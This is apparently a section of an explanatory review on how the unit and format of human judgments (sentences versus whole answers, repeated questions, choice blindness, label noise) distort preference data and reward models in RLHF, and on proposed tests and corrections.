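Memory also distorts ratings, because people tend to judge a long experience by its peak and its ending. In the 2021 study of chatbot conversations, later turns had more influence on overall ratings. That may be reasonable if the last turns determine whether the user got what she needed, but it could also mean that a pleasant goodbye offsets bad advice in the overall rating.

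Luck also matters more when answers are judged by outcomes. Suppose 90 percent of patients do well after reading a complete answer about painkillers, and 80 percent do well after reading one that omits a warning. A developer who looks only at outcomes would need about 200 patients for each answer to have a good chance of detecting the difference, while a pharmacist could notice the missing warning in one reading.

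Finally, months of use can change what people want. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship afterward, although their wellbeing had not improved. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants grew more attached to the model while liking it less. A developer who measured long-term success by how often people came back could count these participants as satisfied.

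## How can a real preference be told from an artifact of the question?

Suppose an annotator gives every sentence of an answer a good mark on Monday and rejects the whole answer on Tuesday. Her sentence marks may be misleading because she ignored how the sentences fit together, or her rejection may be misleading because she skimmed the answer and missed something. Both may be sound if she likes each sentence but not the combination. Or she may be inconsistent, and would have changed some of her ratings even if the questions had stayed the same.

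An elicitation artifact is a pattern in people's answers caused by how they were asked rather than by what they value. The disagreement between Monday and Tuesday doesn't show which judgment, if either, contains one.

### Three views of what a preference is

The usual reading of the Bradley-Terry model is that people have stable preferences and report them with some noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of this view, assuming that people have true preferences that cognitive biases can obscure. If that is right, judgments of parts and judgments of wholes are two imperfect measurements of the same preferences, and a developer should find out which is more accurate or combine them.

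In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argued that people often build their preferences while answering rather than report ones they already have. His evidence included preference reversals, in which two methods of asking that should give the same ranking give different ones. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat earlier researchers' comparison of preferences to the product of architecture rather than archaeology. If preferences are built this way, no unit of judgment is neutral. A developer can still defend judging whole answers, for example because users read whole answers, but can't claim that this uncovers a preference that already existed.

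A third view is that a person's real preference is the one they would keep after reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) defines the target of training as the judgment a person would reach after taking in all the relevant information. On this view either unit can mislead, because someone who reads a whole answer may overlook a wrong dose in the tenth line, and someone who reads line by line may overlook a contradiction between two lines. The better unit is the one whose judgments people would keep after seeing both sets.

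Each view may be right about some questions. Most people have a settled preference for a correct answer over a wrong one, but few have a settled view on how a chatbot should discuss a controversial celebrity.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four types, with examples from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies (unrelated to the reward method of the same name). In each example, one person rated the same reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

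| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real opinion but answers anyway | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | She builds an opinion from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Something goes wrong with the task, such as inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
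| Genuine preference | She has a real opinion, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to different questions about the same value. Someone with a real preference should mostly give matching answers.

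Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classified 57 percent of these cases as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. These shares describe only the inconsistent answers, and the researchers relied partly on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that an answer means what the developer thinks it means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative." Granularity can cause the same problem. An annotator who judges sentences in isolation will give the repeated painkiller warning a high mark every time, and her consistency will make the mark look trustworthy.

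Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. The dataset contains no AI outputs. The researchers scored each person's inconsistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random requests. They then simulated majority votes among five annotators at a time, and report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6 percent of requests.

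The effect may be smaller than the headline figure suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Those 28 requests would be about 18.6 percent of 150, so the headline figure may combine the two. If so, filtering out the less consistent half changed the verdict for only about 11 percent of requests. The paper gives no figure for a randomly chosen half, which would also flip some close votes.

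The more consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering for consistency would make the labels stricter. It is unclear whether the labels would also be better, because an annotator who rates a mild privacy request far below a serious one will look inconsistent on this measure, even though she may be drawing a sensible distinction.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey on rewording, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of reworded requests about harm. The average rating shifted significantly for one pair but not the other. Two participants (about 13 percent) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

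### Asking the same question twice

To tell whether a change of unit altered someone's answer, a researcher needs to know how often that person's answer changes when the question stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides one estimate. For questions they had once asked ChatGPT, participants compared two replies, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

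They preferred the same reply again 68 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) when they had originally called that reply much better and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

If people have a stable leaning and each answer independently matches it with probability $q$, two answers agree when both match or both miss:

$$P(\text{same answer}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

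When $q$ is 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the overall rate. Strong preferences correspond to a $q$ of about 0.85 and slight ones to about 0.71. So if the noise view is right, even slight preferences contain useful information.

The slight preferences could still be random, though, because coin tosses would produce at least 17 matches out of 29 nearly a quarter of the time. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers tested their reward models only on strong preferences, which gives cleaner labels but removes the close cases.

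People answer more consistently on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the sections of 50 research papers twice, and the scores from the two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.891. Neither task measured which text people would rather receive.

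Repeating a question doesn't show whether a different question would get a different answer. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) makes this point about AI annotators and recommends changing the task design while keeping the items the same. Task layout can also affect people's labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language, and their labels differed significantly depending on whether the two questions were on the same screen.

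In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 annotators rate single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between those replies in pairs. The annotators' choices matched the order implied by their ratings 60 percent of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. Only about 12 percent of the choices reversed that order.

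It is unclear how much of the other 40 percent is due to the format. The annotators never repeated either format, so their rate of disagreement with themselves is unknown. The 68 percent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the 40 percent, although the two studies treated ties differently.

### Choice blindness

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not help either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice, using a method psychologists had developed with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected reply and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

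Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One person had chosen a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a stable preference, but it doesn't show that 91 percent of labels are wrong. Annotation platforms don't swap people's choices, and Wu never asked participants to choose again. The original reply was no longer on the screen, so participants may have forgotten the text rather than lacked a preference. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly objected, and some who didn't object gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

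Wu then measured how many wrong labels it takes to weaken a reward model. He trained a smaller and a larger model on about 160,000 comparisons, with a randomly chosen share of the labels reversed. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33 percent.

Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy at predicting the preferred reply, the usual quality check, by less than one percentage point. Some narrowing of the gap between the replies' scores is expected when a model correctly fits noisier labels, and it need not change which reply scores higher. But when 50 percent are reversed, the labels contain no information. Using a model trained on them to choose among up to 64 replies worked no better than choosing at random, yet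 the scores it gave the chosen replies kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying for granularity because changing the unit seems most likely to change close decisions.

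### How an artifact reaches the trained model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how a consistent bias in the labels could pass into a reward model and then into the language model. They focus on annotators working under stress, but their formulas apply equally to a bias caused by the unit.

Consider two versions of the painkiller answer. One opens with the bare reassurance and qualifies it in the next sentence, while the other puts both in one sentence. Suppose people who read the whole answer are evenly split between them. People who judge sentence by sentence prefer the one-sentence version 65 percent of the time, because its opening looks safer. If a fifth of the labels come from sentence-by-sentence judges, the share preferring the one-sentence version is

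$$0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.53$$

A reward model that fits this share gives the one-sentence version a higher score by

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

Reinforcement learning balances this advantage against a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the earlier version of the language model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing the one-sentence version by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, or about 3.3 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that originally wrote each version half the time would then write the one-sentence version 77 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it would do so 92 percent of the time.

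A three-point tilt in the labels has become a strong tendency. Training amplifies real preferences in the same way, so it doesn't separate them from artifacts of the question. The numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has measured how large such an effect is in a real system.

By contrast, if annotators reverse 10 percent of their choices at random, a 70 percent majority shrinks to 66 percent, but the same answer still wins. More labels reduce the remaining uncertainty. For an evenly split question, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. A three-point tilt is therefore hard to distinguish from chance with 100 labels, but looks like a reliable preference with 10,000.

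Two pairs of requests in PluriHarms show that averaging across annotators does not always remove the effect of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the requests in each pair equivalent apart from their wording. For a pair about finding software weaknesses, 22 percent of annotators rated the two requests more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar 24 percent did so, and the averages differed by about 15 points, at 79.6 and 64.7.

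Checking whether pooled results reproduce won't reveal a bias shared by all the judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found that the halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But if everyone uses the same interface, any artifact it produces will appear in both halves.

Xing shows that a reward model can go wrong even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B the second best and C the worst. A's advantages are hard to notice, while B's advantage over C is obvious. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the results might be:

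| Comparison | Wins for the better answer | Wins for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52 | 48 |
| A against C | 55 | 45 |
| B against C | 73 | 27 |

When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. B has 121 wins and A has 107, so B ranks first, even though A beat both of the other answers. Judging smaller pieces might fix this by making A's advantages easier to see. The disagreement between the two units would then suggest that the overall judgments had missed something.

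### A test for separating the explanations

An experiment could distinguish a real preference from an artifact of the question by having the same people judge the same text in several ways. Comparing different groups would mix the effect of the unit being judged with differences in taste.

The researchers would collect answers from a model and have each annotator judge the sentences alone, the sentences in context and the whole answer. To judge a sentence in context, she would rate the answer before and after the sentence appears. She would do these tasks in random order, several days apart, so that she couldn't copy her earlier verdict. She would also answer some questions twice, with identical wording. If her judgments of each unit match her real leaning 80 percent of the time, then even two units that measure the same preference will agree only 68 percent of the time, so only disagreement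 above 32 percent is evidence that the unit matters.

Next, the researchers would change how an answer is divided without changing its words. Some annotators would see it as continuous text, others in four boxes, and others in eight, and all would give one overall rating. A consistent difference between these groups must come from the layout.

They would then check additivity by removing sentences. In the earlier example, the painkiller answer was worth 5 with both warnings, 5 with either one and 3 with neither. If the warnings contributed independently, the following sum would be zero:

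$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither}) = 5 - 5 - 5 + 3 = -2$$

The result shows that the warnings really do overlap in value, and is not an artifact. If each rating has a random error of 1 point, this sum has an error of 2, so we could learn little from one annotator's ratings. Averaging over 100 annotators would reduce the error to about 0.2.

Finally, the researchers would show each annotator her conflicting judgments and ask which she wants to keep. Tversky and Kahneman did something similar when they showed people the gambles already combined. Because of choice blindness, people may defend whatever the page presents as their opinion, so the researchers should vary which judgment appears first, let people reject both, and ask again a few days later. A control group should reconsider the answer without seeing its earlier judgments.

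| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Judgments of different units conflict no more often than repeated judgments predict | Ordinary inconsistency |
| The overall rating changes with the boxes | An artifact of the layout |
| Isolated scores don't add up to the overall rating, but scores in context do | The sentences affect each other's value, and both sets of judgments may be sound |
| Scores in context don't add up either | The annotator ignored the context or missed something in the whole |
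| People keep the same kind of judgment after seeing both, and still do days later | That unit better reflects their considered view |

The last finding would most convince someone who holds the reflection view. A follower of Slovic could reply that the confrontation constructs another preference. Even so, developers would probably rather train on a judgment that people still endorse after seeing the alternative than on one they abandon.

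No published study seems to have run this whole test on AI outputs. Dsouza and Kovatchev came close by having the same people return at different times, but they compared ratings with choices rather than judgments of parts with judgments of wholes. CH-Wang and colleagues had the same people judge passages and whole answers, but always passages first, and told them to think about their marks on the passages before making an overall choice. Those marks may therefore have influenced the overall choices.

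### Can developers correct the labels afterward?

The simplest remedy is to repeat some questions and drop annotators who contradict themselves, or give their answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of a job with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. Filtering should reduce random error, but it would keep an annotator who consistently judges every sentence in isolation.

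They also suggest asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately when an overall judgment is unstable. These finer-grained answers may be steadier, but the developer must then decide how to weight them.

A developer could also combine two kinds of judgment. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697). But comparisons don't show whether a painting is good or just better than the one it was compared with, so the researchers used comparisons to set the order and ratings to fix the scale. This makes sense if both methods measure the same quality, but if judgments of parts and wholes reflect different things, combining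 them would hide the conflict.

Horter and colleagues try to correct the labels directly. An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates the probability $D$ that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, a choice with a 20 percent chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80 percent chance gets 0.05. The reward model multiplies the score gap by this weight in the Bradley-Terry formula, so it learns little from suspicious choices.

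They tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The labels were simulated, and three out of four favored the biased answer. The original language model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time. Training with ordinary weights lowered this to about 2 percent, while training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6 percent.

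The method worked only where the judge could recognize the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for types of bias that the judge identified more than 85 percent of the time, but by a point at most for types it identified less than 55 percent of the time. The researchers also used a small set of examples with known answers to correct the judge's errors.

There is usually no such answer key for granularity. The judge could discount an annotator's sentence scores as too narrow only if he already knew that her overall verdict was the better guide. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI system overrules what people say they prefer. Xing's analysis adds a technical obstacle, since comparisons alone can't distinguish a small difference in value from a large one that people failed to notice. Extra measurements can help. In one dataset of visual comparisons, response times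 gave information about the size of the difference that was missing from the choices.
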